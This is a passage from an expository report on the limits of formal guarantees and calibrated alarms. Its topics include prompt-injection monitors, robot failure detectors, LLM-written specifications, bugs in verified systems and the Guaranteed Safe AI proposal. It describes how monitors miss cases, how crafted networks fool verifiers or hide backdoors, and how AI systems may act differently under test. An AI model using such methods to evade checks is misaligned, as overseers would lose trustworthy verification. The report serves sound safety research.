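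AgentDojo had enough calibration cases, but its threshold failed on the test data, where the alarm went off in 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.67 percent, exceeding the stated limit of 10 percent. Gao calculated that a result this bad would have a probability of about 0.2 percent if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. They probably didn't, since the two sets used different user tasks. The threshold was calculated correctly for the calibration tasks but didn't carry over to the test tasks. Without a stated limit, the false-alarm rate might have seemed ordinary.

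A second AgentDojo probe shows that a probe can rank attempts well and still be of little use at a particular threshold. It had an AUROC of 0.92 when Gao scored each of the agent's attempts separately. At the threshold for a 5 percent limit, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction, and at the threshold for 10 percent it detected four. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 such cases and therefore classifies the test as having too little data, but two more cases would hardly have changed the result.

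Counting false alarms also requires a decision about what counts as one case. Each AgentDojo case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the whole case. If an alarm has a 5 percent chance of going off at each harmless attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm grows quickly:

| Attempts per task | Chance of at least one false alarm |
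|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

A team that specifies "at most 5 percent false alarms" but measures the rate per attempt could interrupt 40 percent of its users' harmless tasks. Gao chose ten attempts per task as a stress test for systems that retry, and the results varied sharply with other numbers of attempts. An ordinary agent that tries once would need its own calibration.

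Probes can still improve detection. With a 5 percent false-alarm limit, a monitor that used only the text detected 38 percent of high-stakes inputs, and adding the probe raised this to 64 percent. Training a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates may also help. When Gao trained the refusal probe this way, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with a 10 percent limit it detected 81 percent of refusals instead of 78, with fewer false alarms. Gao treats this result as exploratory because the test results were already known. A version for the 5 percent limit did worse than the original probe.

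### When the data change

The calculations above assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the alarm will meet in use. They also cover only the configuration the team tested, as Tan notes, so a new version of the model needs a new test.

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested an alarm threshold on cases different from those used to set it. The experiment used an existing guardrail that flags an email agent's reply if it closely resembles the messages the agent retrieved, since a close copy might be passing on an attacker's instruction. Xiao set a new threshold from 192 legitimate replies, allowing at most three false alarms, then applied it to 192 replies to requests written from other templates. Two language models wrote the replies.

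| Model writing the replies | False alarms in calibration | False alarms on new templates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 192 | 15 of 192 (7.8%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 of 192 | 69 of 192 (35.9%) |

The stricter threshold also eliminated nearly all of the guardrail's detections. Of the 19 Luna replies that passed on a working instruction, the guardrail detected 11 at the original threshold of 0.5 but only one at the new threshold. In an earlier experiment, where calibration and test requests shared templates, the new threshold gave no false alarms on the test replies but missed all 13 working instructions.

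The sample size may have been part of the problem, since the 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates. Even a threshold above every score from 24 independent templates would support an error limit no lower than about 12 percent. That might explain Luna's result, but hardly Sol's. Xiao changed both the templates and the format of the source records, so the experiment can't show which change caused the problem.

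An alarm threshold can exceed its stated error rate when the mix of requests shifts, even if each kind of request stays the same. Suppose half of an alarm's harmless requests are about software, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and half are about medicine, with a rate of 9 percent. The overall rate is 5 percent. If medical requests grow to 80 percent, the overall rate rises to 7.4 percent, though users who ask about medicine had a rate of 9 percent all along. Rates were similarly uneven in one of Gao's AgentDojo tests. A text-based monitor gave two false alarms, an overall rate of 2.7 percent of harmless cases, but both came from the Slack tasks, where the rate was 14 percent.

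Developers can check such groups separately if they know which groups matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for groups nobody defined beforehand. They compared a model's confidence in each answer with whether the answer was right, and trained a network to place inputs close together when the confidence was wrong in the same direction. They then averaged the errors among neighbouring inputs to find regions where the model was overconfident or underconfident. In an artificial dataset with three known groups, where the errors nearly cancelled in the overall check, the errors recovered this way correlated with the true ones at 0.95.

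They then applied the method to 12 language models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. These regions held 41 percent of the test examples on average. In one case, Qwen3-8B predicted which of two answers people preferred and seemed only moderately miscalibrated overall. The method found errors in opposite directions, which splitting the data by the dataset's own labels, "helpful" and "harmless", did not fully reveal.

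Standard calibration corrections apply the same adjustment to every answer with the same confidence. In this study, they improved calibration overall but often worsened it for inputs where the model had been well calibrated. Correcting each region of inputs separately worked better. The study tested base models, which lack the later training that turns them into assistants, and it measured confidence in answers, not false alarms. Its results are still a reason to doubt that a threshold with an acceptable average error works equally well for every kind of request.

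### Robots: a limit on false alarms but not on misses

Many robots controlled by neural networks plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans overlap in time, so a monitor can measure how much they differ. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called STAC that adds up these differences during a task. A robot that keeps switching between going left and right around an obstacle gets a high total and is likely to fail.

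STAC sets its threshold at a level that 95 percent of the successful calibration runs stay below. Conformal prediction limits false alarms to 5 percent on average, as long as later successful runs resemble the earlier ones. The share of failures that STAC misses has no such limit, because the calibration data contain no failures. In simulated tasks where the robot usually failed without switching plans, for example by stalling or drifting away, STAC caught only 44 percent of failures. Agia added a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. Together, STAC and the model caught 93 percent of failures, but false alarms rose by 7 percent.

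In a test with a real robot that pushed a chair, the calibration set had only ten successful runs, too few to meet a 5 percent limit on false alarms even on average. If the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, the next successful run has a 1 in 11 (9 percent) chance of exceeding it. The monitor gave one false alarm in ten successful test runs, which is consistent with a 9 percent rate, but ten runs are too few to establish it.

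Agia notes that a guarantee on detecting failures would require failed runs in the calibration data. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected such data for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. They used *Learn then Test* to set both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of failures detected before they happen, with 90 percent confidence. They repeated the calibration in 14 runs with different tasks held out, and compared it with a conformal method that limits only false alarms.

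| | *Learn then Test* | Conformal method |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no threshold | 4 to 7 of 14, depending on the limits | None |
| Limit on false alarms met, familiar tasks | All runs with a threshold | 57 to 71% of runs |
| Limit on false alarms met, new tasks | 40 to 86% of runs with a threshold | At most 21% of runs |

The comparison somewhat favours *Learn then Test*, because its percentages leave out the runs in which it returned no threshold, and those were probably the hardest. The conformal method's record on familiar tasks is also consistent with its guarantee, which holds only on average. In the earlier example with 19 cases, individual thresholds exceeded the limit 38 percent of the time. But someone who read "5 percent false alarms" as a promise about one robot would have been misled.

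*Learn then Test* found no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. This is useful information because the false-alarm limits that Podolinsky and colleagues tried, from 10 to 50 percent, were not very demanding. Neither method has a guarantee on new tasks, and false-alarm rates there often exceeded the limits even in runs where *Learn then Test* had found a threshold.

### What a specification leaves to testing

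*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right threshold for a monitor to intervene "cannot be obtained from a formal specification alone". The paper recommends finding it by testing the system around known failures and proven safety boundaries, but says that a threshold set this way carries no formal guarantee.

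They are right that the threshold has to come from data. In the earlier example, the team chose 0.10 to meet "at most 5 percent false alarms" because of how one model scored 200 requests, and another model would need a different threshold. But the team needed the requirement to decide how many requests to collect and which thresholds to reject. Unlike the testing that Zheng and colleagues describe, *Learn then Test* also gives a statistical guarantee, provided the test cases are a random sample of those in use. Tests concentrated around known failures are good for finding misses, but they are not a random sample, so a false-alarm rate measured on them could be very different from the rate in ordinary use. A team therefore needs both these tests and tests on a random sample.

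The limit itself also needs a justification, and writing down the error rates makes it easier to judge. Podolinsky and colleagues use them to calculate how often an alarm is real. If a share π of all cases are harmful, the alarm catches a share β of those, and it goes off for a share α of the harmless ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Suppose 1 percent of requests are harmful and the alarm catches 90 percent of them. With false alarms at the 5 percent limit, only 15 percent of alarms are real, and the people who check them may stop taking them seriously. If the team wants at least half of the alarms to be real, it has to lower the limit to about 0.9 percent. Showing that the alarm meets the new limit takes at least 332 harmless requests without a false alarm, compared with 59 for the 5 percent limit.

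## How a system can meet its specification and still fail

An alarm can pass the test for its error limit and still fail the people who rely on it, because the limit is only one of the steps between what people need and what the running system does. A system proved to meet its specification can fail for the same reason. The table breaks the safe-distance rule for cars into these steps.

| Step | In the safe-distance rule | How the step can fail |
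|---|---|---|
| Human need | Nobody gets hurt in a rear-end collision | |
| Specification | The gap is at least d | It leaves out a danger, such as a pedestrian |
| Model | The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | A real car brakes harder |
| Proof | A car that keeps the gap never hits the one in front | The reasoning is wrong, or covers only cases that never occur |
| Checking tool | A theorem prover accepts the proof | The prover has a bug |
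| Running system | Software measures the gap and brakes | The software misreads the gap |

Each of the five steps after the human need has failed in practice. Suppose each has a 95 percent chance of being sound, independently of the others. The whole chain then has a 77 percent chance of being sound. Making the proof certain raises this to only 81 percent, because the other four steps still have a 95 percent chance each. If people who hear of the proof put the chance close to 100 percent, the difference is false assurance.

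### A Wi-Fi handshake with a missing property

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, the two exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that this exchange, called the 4-way handshake, keeps the key secret, and had separately proved that the encryption is secure. For more than a decade, the only known attack on the handshake was guessing passwords. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) then presented KRACK, an attack in which the attacker tricks a device into reinstalling a key it is already using. This resets a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, so the encryption stops protecting messages as it should.

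The attack did not contradict either proof. One proof covered the handshake and the other covered the encryption, while the attack exploited the step where the handshake passes the key to the encryption. The attacker did not need to learn the key, so the handshake still had the property researchers had proved. Nobody had specified that a device must not reinstall a key in use. Vanhoef writes that, given the proofs, one "might reasonably assume" that the design was secure.

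Researchers also found a way around one of the official countermeasures, which led to a second patch. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger write in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* that, before their work, no formal argument had shown that the patches prevent the attacks. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and their analysis took about 12 person-months. Their model reproduced the known attacks before they used it to check the patches, which is good evidence that it included the behaviour missing from the earlier proofs. Experts could name the handshake's missing property once they had seen the attack, but whether they could name the right properties for advanced AI is disputed.

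### Specifications written by language models

A specification can also state the wrong requirement, and this risk matters more now that language models write specifications as well as code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested how often model-written specifications do this. They used 1,403 short C programs that people wrote for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers.

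For each program, a language model received the code and the contest's requirement in English, but no hint about whether the code was correct. It wrote a specification in ACSL, a formal language for C programs, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that the program met it. If the program was faulty, verification against a faithful specification should fail. The researchers also ran each specification on up to 40 of the contest's test cases to see which wrong answers it accepted. They tested three models with extended reasoning switched off.

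| Result for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful specification, program fails | 222 | 219 | 235 |
| Specification doesn't match the requirement, program fails | 103 | 109 | 156 |
| Specification follows the faulty code, program passes | 48 | 36 | 27 |
| Specification too weak to expose the fault, program passes | 35 | 33 | 6 |
| Program fails, but faithfulness unclear | 82 | 116 | 303 |
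| Not valid ACSL | 413 | 390 | 176 |

All three models wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the faulty programs. That figure is rough because the automatic labels agreed only moderately with human judgement, and because a specification that rejected every answer could count as faithful under the published criteria. GPT-5.5 also wrote many specifications too complex for the tests to classify, some of which may be faithful.

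Specifications that match the faulty code are less common but more dangerous, because the faulty program then passes verification. To judge how much a pass tells us, we also need to know how many correct programs pass. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's specifications passed 73 of the 500 correct programs and 83 of the 903 faulty ones, so more than half of the programs that passed were faulty. The share was 47 percent for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 21 percent for GPT-5.5. These shares are inflated because the benchmark contains almost twice as many faulty programs as correct ones. With equal numbers, they would be about 39, 33 and 13 percent. Passing a GPT-5.5 specification is therefore useful evidence that a program is correct, but far weaker evidence than most people would expect from "formally verified".

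A failure also reveals little, since three quarters of the correct programs failed even with GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues found that HoarePrompt, which has a language model reason about a program in ordinary language, was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement.

### Optimising for a pass

Many behaviours usually satisfy the same specification, and an optimiser tends to find the one that scores best on its objective, even if that behaviour satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming. For example, an alarm that never goes off meets any limit on false alarms. Roy and colleagues saw a related problem when their game character stayed within all five limits but never learned to reach its goal.

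The results on generated specifications show how this could happen to a developer who measures quality by pass rate. GPT-5.5's specifications passed 25.2 percent of the correct programs when it received both the requirement and the code, and 36.6 percent when it received only the code. A developer who chose the prompt with the higher pass rate would leave out the requirement, the only input that could show that a program is wrong.

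One of the programs shows the difference. It counts the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern of size n by returning 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that the result must equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and Frama-C immediately proved that the program met it. Given the requirement as well, GPT-5.5 defined the pattern one layer at a time, as the requirement does, and Frama-C could not prove that the formula gives the same number. The specification that passed only repeats the program, so if the programmer had written + 2 by mistake, a specification copied from the code would have passed too.

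Letting a model revise its specification after each verification result can create the same pressure. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone before it saw the code. Another language model judged the specifications and could accept one even if the program failed. Across the three models, this method raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 676 to 799, or from 25 to 29 percent of attempts. But specifications that were wrong, too weak or copied from the code did not consistently become rarer. For GPT-5.5, the revisions raised the number of passing correct programs from 110 to 166, while the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs fell from 256 to 251. That drop is too small to show that revision does harm, but the improvement on correct programs did not carry over to faulty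 ones.

Training can hide a violation instead of removing it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this deliberately in *SoundnessBench* to create test cases for verifiers. They trained networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting the usual searches for counterexamples. After they discarded the counterexamples that a stronger search could find, 206 remained in 26 networks. A developer who keeps retraining a system until a falsification tool finds nothing might hide violations in a similar way by accident.

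### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even if some crash or messages go missing. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The team searched for more than eight months for errors in the protocols that keep the servers consistent and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

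| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| "Shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and the disk | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically totaled only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what the proofs relied on. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang.

Some of these bugs came from false assumptions. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers each message exactly once, but its servers used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. An old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one, so a client might see the reply to a request but not the request itself, which Chapar's guarantee was supposed to rule out. The developers correctly replied that the guarantee holds if the network meets the stated conditions, but a client on a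 network that duplicates messages could still see the wrong data.

Other bugs were in the running system. Verdi's servers periodically save their state to disk to recover after a crash. The unverified code for saving it deleted the old copy before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. If a recovering server temporarily could not open the saved copy, it started as if no copy existed and answered clients without the effects of earlier operations.

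Verified code can still crash. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed the server that was helping the lagging one catch up. The proof did not account for memory limits.

An example program for Chapar included a check that could never fail. The check was meant to confirm that anyone who sees a post about a new photo can also see the photo. However, it tested whether the post was not empty, and it ran only if the post existed, so the result was always true. It should have tested the photo instead. Anyone who saw only that the check had passed would have believed that it confirmed the guarantee.

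The worst bug in the tools was in IronFleet's build program. If the prover crashed, the build program still reported that the code had passed verification, even if the code asserted something false. The build program stopped reading the verifier's output after a message that listed no errors, so it missed the next message, which reported the crash. IronFleet's developers had also distributed the prover with incompatible libraries, which made it crash. All the critical tool bugs were in such supporting programs, not in the parts that check proofs.

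### Rounding errors in neural-network verifiers

The core calculation of a neural network verifier can also be wrong. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In the common 64-bit format, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, even though the network rounds its results when it runs.

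Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether the difference matters. They used MIPVerify, a "complete" verifier, which should either prove a property or find a counterexample. The property was robustness, which means that no change up to a given size alters an image's classification. They ran the networks on 32 certified images from each of two datasets, using five standard methods of calculation, for a total of 320 cases.

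In each case they dimmed the image until MIPVerify only just certified it, then searched for a nearby image that the network classified differently. They found one in 82 cases, 66 with photographs and 16 with handwritten digits. In those cases, the certificate did not guarantee how the running network would behave. The calculation method made a large difference. The fastest one on graphics processors accounted for 32 of the 82, out of 64 attempts. The rate for ordinary images would be much lower, because these images were chosen to lie at the edge of what MIPVerify would certify.

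Jia and Rinard warn against solving this with a small safety margin, such as verifying a limit of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Without a bound on the rounding errors, nobody knows whether the margin is large enough. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed how large the errors can get. They built a small network in which rounding made a whole class of outputs disappear from MIPVerify's calculation. MIPVerify approved the network with all three of the solvers they tried and at every setting. They also showed that someone could add such a network to an ordinary one to hide a backdoor, a secret trigger for unwanted behaviour. Changing the network's weights very slightly defeats this attack, but they expect that other attacks exist.

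Later work has fixed part of the problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a different kind of certifier, which calculates how quickly a network's output can change. This certifier had been formally verified and uses exact arithmetic, but it still issued false certificates because the networks round their results. On normally trained networks, Murray found such errors only for input changes of at most about 0.000002, and none at the sizes people usually test, which range from 0.141 to 0.3.

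The result was different when Murray altered a network's internal numbers to make the rounding errors large. The altered network still classified 98.33 percent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.40 percent before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray found counterexamples showing that 24 of these certificates were false. Similarly altered networks for clothing and photographs had 204 and 370 false certificates. Rounding therefore seems to be a minor problem for networks from a trusted developer, but a serious one when the developer might want to deceive the verifier.

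Murray then developed a certifier with a proven bound on rounding errors. It rejects all the certificates that the searches had refuted, and on most of the networks tested it rejects few correct ones. So far it handles only simple, fully connected networks. Murray checked the theory with a theorem prover, but the certifier that people would run is a separate, unverified Python program, which may not implement the theory correctly.

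The car-parts manufacturer Continental (2026) presented a verifier designed to give correct bounds regardless of the order in which a computer adds numbers. General software verifiers can analyse a network's actual code, including its rounding, but according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) they do not scale well to large networks.

Ordinary programming errors remain common. At the 2026 verification competition described earlier, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list 955 such results for Agate (an early version of a new tool), 94 for NeuralSAT (which came fourth) and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. The organisers had also tightened their rules to require counterexamples to respect the input limits exactly. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples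 that slightly exceeded those limits, so one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it.

Comparing tools reveals a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In a 2023 competition, the tool Marabou reported that it had verified every problem in a set about image classifiers, and no other entrant could refute the results. They later turned out to be unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* addresses this gap with problems that have hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof for one of them must be wrong. Zhou and colleagues used these problems to find bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. The competition's organisers eventually want tools to output a proof of each property they report as verified, so that a separate program can check it.

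### Whether proofs make people overconfident

These cases show that guarantees can be misleading, but there is little evidence on whether they make people more careless. Vanhoef's remark that one might assume a proved handshake to be secure is an anecdote, and neither Vanhoef nor Fonseca and colleagues measured how much people trusted the systems they studied. The proofs may have discouraged people from looking for attacks on the handshake, but the attack might have been just as hard to find without the proofs.

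IronFleet's server carries out each request only once, even if the request arrives twice, but its specification does not require this. The developers said they already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. Fonseca and colleagues write that, although they are experts, it was not obvious to them at first. People who only hear that a system is verified may therefore not understand the limits of its specification, even if the people who wrote it understand them well.

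The evidence on precise numbers is no better. Amazon's "soundness" score for its policy checker could easily mislead readers about how often an approval is wrong, but An and colleagues did not test how readers understood it. A direct test would be to describe the same system to several groups, mention a proof or an exact error rate to only some of them, and compare how closely each group supervises the system.

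### Safeguards and how well they work

Most of these failures have a known countermeasure. For a faulty specification, the simplest is to have someone else review it. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that developers who did not write the specification write tests for it. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, automate part of such a review. One language model translates the formal specification back into English without access to the original requirement, and another checks whether the result matches that requirement. To measure how well such methods work, Amster and Baker collected 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, each labelled as matching or not. This kind of review can find a requirement that was changed when it was translated into formal language, but not one that nobody wrote down, as with the Wi-Fi handshake.

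A team can also prove properties of the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one request to add to the counter could leave it at any value. This absurd result confirmed that IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request many times.

Another method is to break the program on purpose and see whether verification still passes. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet's code to switch off its protection against repeated requests, and the program still passed. They then wrote a tool that makes such changes at random. To find a change that disabled the protection but still passed, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third. The method works best when a developer already suspects where the gap is. The 903 faulty contest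 programs served as a similar test of generated specifications. Developers can also test a verifier by giving it a plainly false statement, and if it accepts the statement, it is broken. This test would have caught the bug in IronFleet's build program.

Teams should also confirm that a requirement's conditions can occur and that its check can fail. Mavridou and colleagues found this way that their autopilot model could never enter one of its modes. A developer who had tested Chapar's photo check on a case with a post but no photo would have seen that it still passed.

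Assumptions about the outside world need tests of their own. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and returns false errors, all of which a real network or operating system may do. It detected 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so it would probably detect a smaller share of new ones. They also suggest monitoring how much memory verified code uses. A self-driving car could similarly record how hard the cars ahead brake and report any braking harder than the assumed maximum. The report may come too late to prevent a collision, but it would show that the assumption needs to change.

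All these safeguards take effort, so it matters whether verified systems fail less often than others. Fonseca and colleagues examined 555 bugs reported within a year in four unverified distributed systems. Twelve were in the protocols, where the verified systems had none. The comparison supports verification, but not strongly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many users to report bugs, while the verified ones were prototypes. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objects that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques, given the same resources. Antithesis, which sells software testing, believes that systems using one of these protocols would have far more bugs if nobody had specified it formally, but that their code is only as reliable as its programmers'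 assumptions (*Finding bugs in Raft implementations*).

An earlier study of compilers, the programs that translate source code for a computer to run, came closer to an even comparison. Fonseca and colleagues report that its researchers tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a formally verified compiler. The other ten averaged more than 31 bugs each, although they may also have had more features to test.

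Fonseca and colleagues explain the benefit of verification as redundancy. For a verified property to fail, the program must contain an error and the specification or the tool must contain another error that hides it. If each error has a 10 percent chance of occurring and the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 percent. But the errors are not independent if the specification comes from the code. When a language model copies a programmer's mistake into the specification, the chance of an undetected failure stays close to 10 percent.

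## Whether formal guarantees can cover advanced AI systems

The verified systems described so far had narrow jobs, such as keeping copies of data consistent or advising a pilot to climb. A general-purpose AI system may write software, advise patients or order laboratory materials, and the harm it does depends on what happens in the world afterwards. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to extend formal guarantees to such systems. They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence, because testers may miss a failure and a capable system might behave differently when it recognises a test.

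Trying to obtain a formal guarantee for an advanced AI system could reveal errors even if no one can obtain one.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then calculates whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces a proof or a bound that others can check.

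Suppose a delivery robot crosses a hospital corridor 200 times per shift. According to the world model, the chance that someone steps in front of it on any crossing is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, and its brakes fail once in 5,000 emergency stops. The specification allows a collision probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per shift. With the lower figure for people stepping out, the probability is about

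200 × 1/1,000 × 1/5,000 = 0.00004

which is within the limit. With the higher figure it is 0.0002, twice the limit. The verifier has to use the less favourable figure, so it rejects the robot.

The range in this example reflects what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for it by letting the world model return a set of probability distributions instead of one. They suggest treating people similarly. The model would list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier would check the specification against each possibility.

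The verifier can check each plan an AI system proposes instead of the network that produced it, so the network can remain a black box. This matters because today's verifiers cannot handle networks anywhere near the size of a large language model. The AI can also supply the proof without anyone having to trust the AI. Finding a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one.

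They rank possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows three versions of each.

| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
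| Specification | Human judges' impressions | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of what people want in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | An automated search for failures | A proven bound on the probability of failure |

The search for violations in the transmission model belongs in the middle column of the last row. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs at least a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked, and the search could not provide one.

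### Where the numbers would come from

People have to supply all the inputs to the verifier's calculation. For the hospital robot, the brake failure rate could come from tests. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is below 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 emergency stops without a failure. The chance of somebody stepping out could come from watching the corridor, but people may grow careless once they are used to the robot. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about drivers, who may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get to know them.

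The world model itself may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

The next table applies the formula to a system that takes one step per minute.

| Chance that the model is wrong, per step | Guarantee for one day | Guarantee for one year |
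|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 86.6% | Practically none |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.86% | 59% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99.5% |

These are minimum values, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm. But a useful guarantee for a year requires an extremely reliable model. Establishing an error rate of 1 in 100 million by testing alone would take about 300 million independent steps without an error, or 570 years at one step per minute. Running many copies at once could shorten that, but the test steps would still have to resemble those in later use, and Dalrymple and colleagues say one should assume they won't. They suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. The column for one day supports this suggestion.

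People have to set the limit in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues write that it should express "societal risk criteria", ideally chosen by collective deliberation. Their formal definition requires only that the verifier's result lie in a "permissible set", and they propose no values for it. This is reasonable in a general framework, but it leaves the same gap as IEEE 2846, which lists the assumptions a self-driving car needs without setting their values. They count it as an advantage that regulators and the public could see the number and object to it.

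Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of harm shows how formalising a concept can expose a missing threshold. It scores every outcome from 0 to 1 and sets a "default utility", the score that counts as normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and another action would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a drug that leaves a patient at 0.6, when another drug would have left the patient at 0.8. The advice did harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. Someone who asked only that the adviser "avoid harm" might never notice that they needed to set a default. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say it would be difficult to use in a complex world model.

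### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the proposal requires far more from its models than structural engineers require from the models they use to estimate what a building or bridge can bear. A proof is about symbols, and its conclusion applies to the world only as far as those symbols describe it correctly. The physical world is too complex to model exactly, and nobody can measure its present state completely.

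The point about symbols is correct. The safe-distance rule is an example, since its proof doesn't cover a front car that brakes harder than assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection, arguing that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model only makes these beliefs explicit. Tests do depend on such beliefs too. This is a reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong.

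Their answer on exact modelling is better. An inexact model can still support a proof if it covers everything that can happen, even if it also covers things that can't. The safe regions for ACAS X hold for every permitted pilot response, so nobody had to predict how a particular pilot would react. But covering more possibilities makes a system more cautious, as with the car that allows for every pedestrian sprinting. An AI adviser that allows for every possible reaction to its advice might be unable to give any advice at all.

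Dalrymple and colleagues also hope to build some models up from physics, whose laws are very accurate for everyday conditions. Critics reply that these laws rarely let anyone calculate what a complicated object will do, so engineers use separate approximations for each problem and add generous safety margins. The history of bridges, which Dalrymple and colleagues cite in support of their own approach, fits the critics' view. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later helped engineers reduce the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade, but they did so without proofs from the laws of physics.

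The objection about measurement is the hardest to answer. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in the measured starting state can grow quickly. If an error of 0.1 percent doubles every day, it reaches 12.8 percent in a week, and measuring ten times more accurately delays growth to that size by only a little over three days. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics would not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and allow cautiously for what remains unknown, which again requires justifying ε.

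Proponents of formal guarantees also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must live in a world predictable enough to model. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs just one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while the verifier has to cover every plan it approves. The attacker's understanding of the world might also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

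### Guarantees for parts of the problem

Supporters of formal guarantees have also answered Dickson by narrowing the aim. They propose to design new systems that can be verified, rather than to verify arbitrary existing ones. Some concentrate on protecting computers and other infrastructure from attack by AI, which does not require a proof that the AI is well behaved. Critics agree that this would be useful but point out that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

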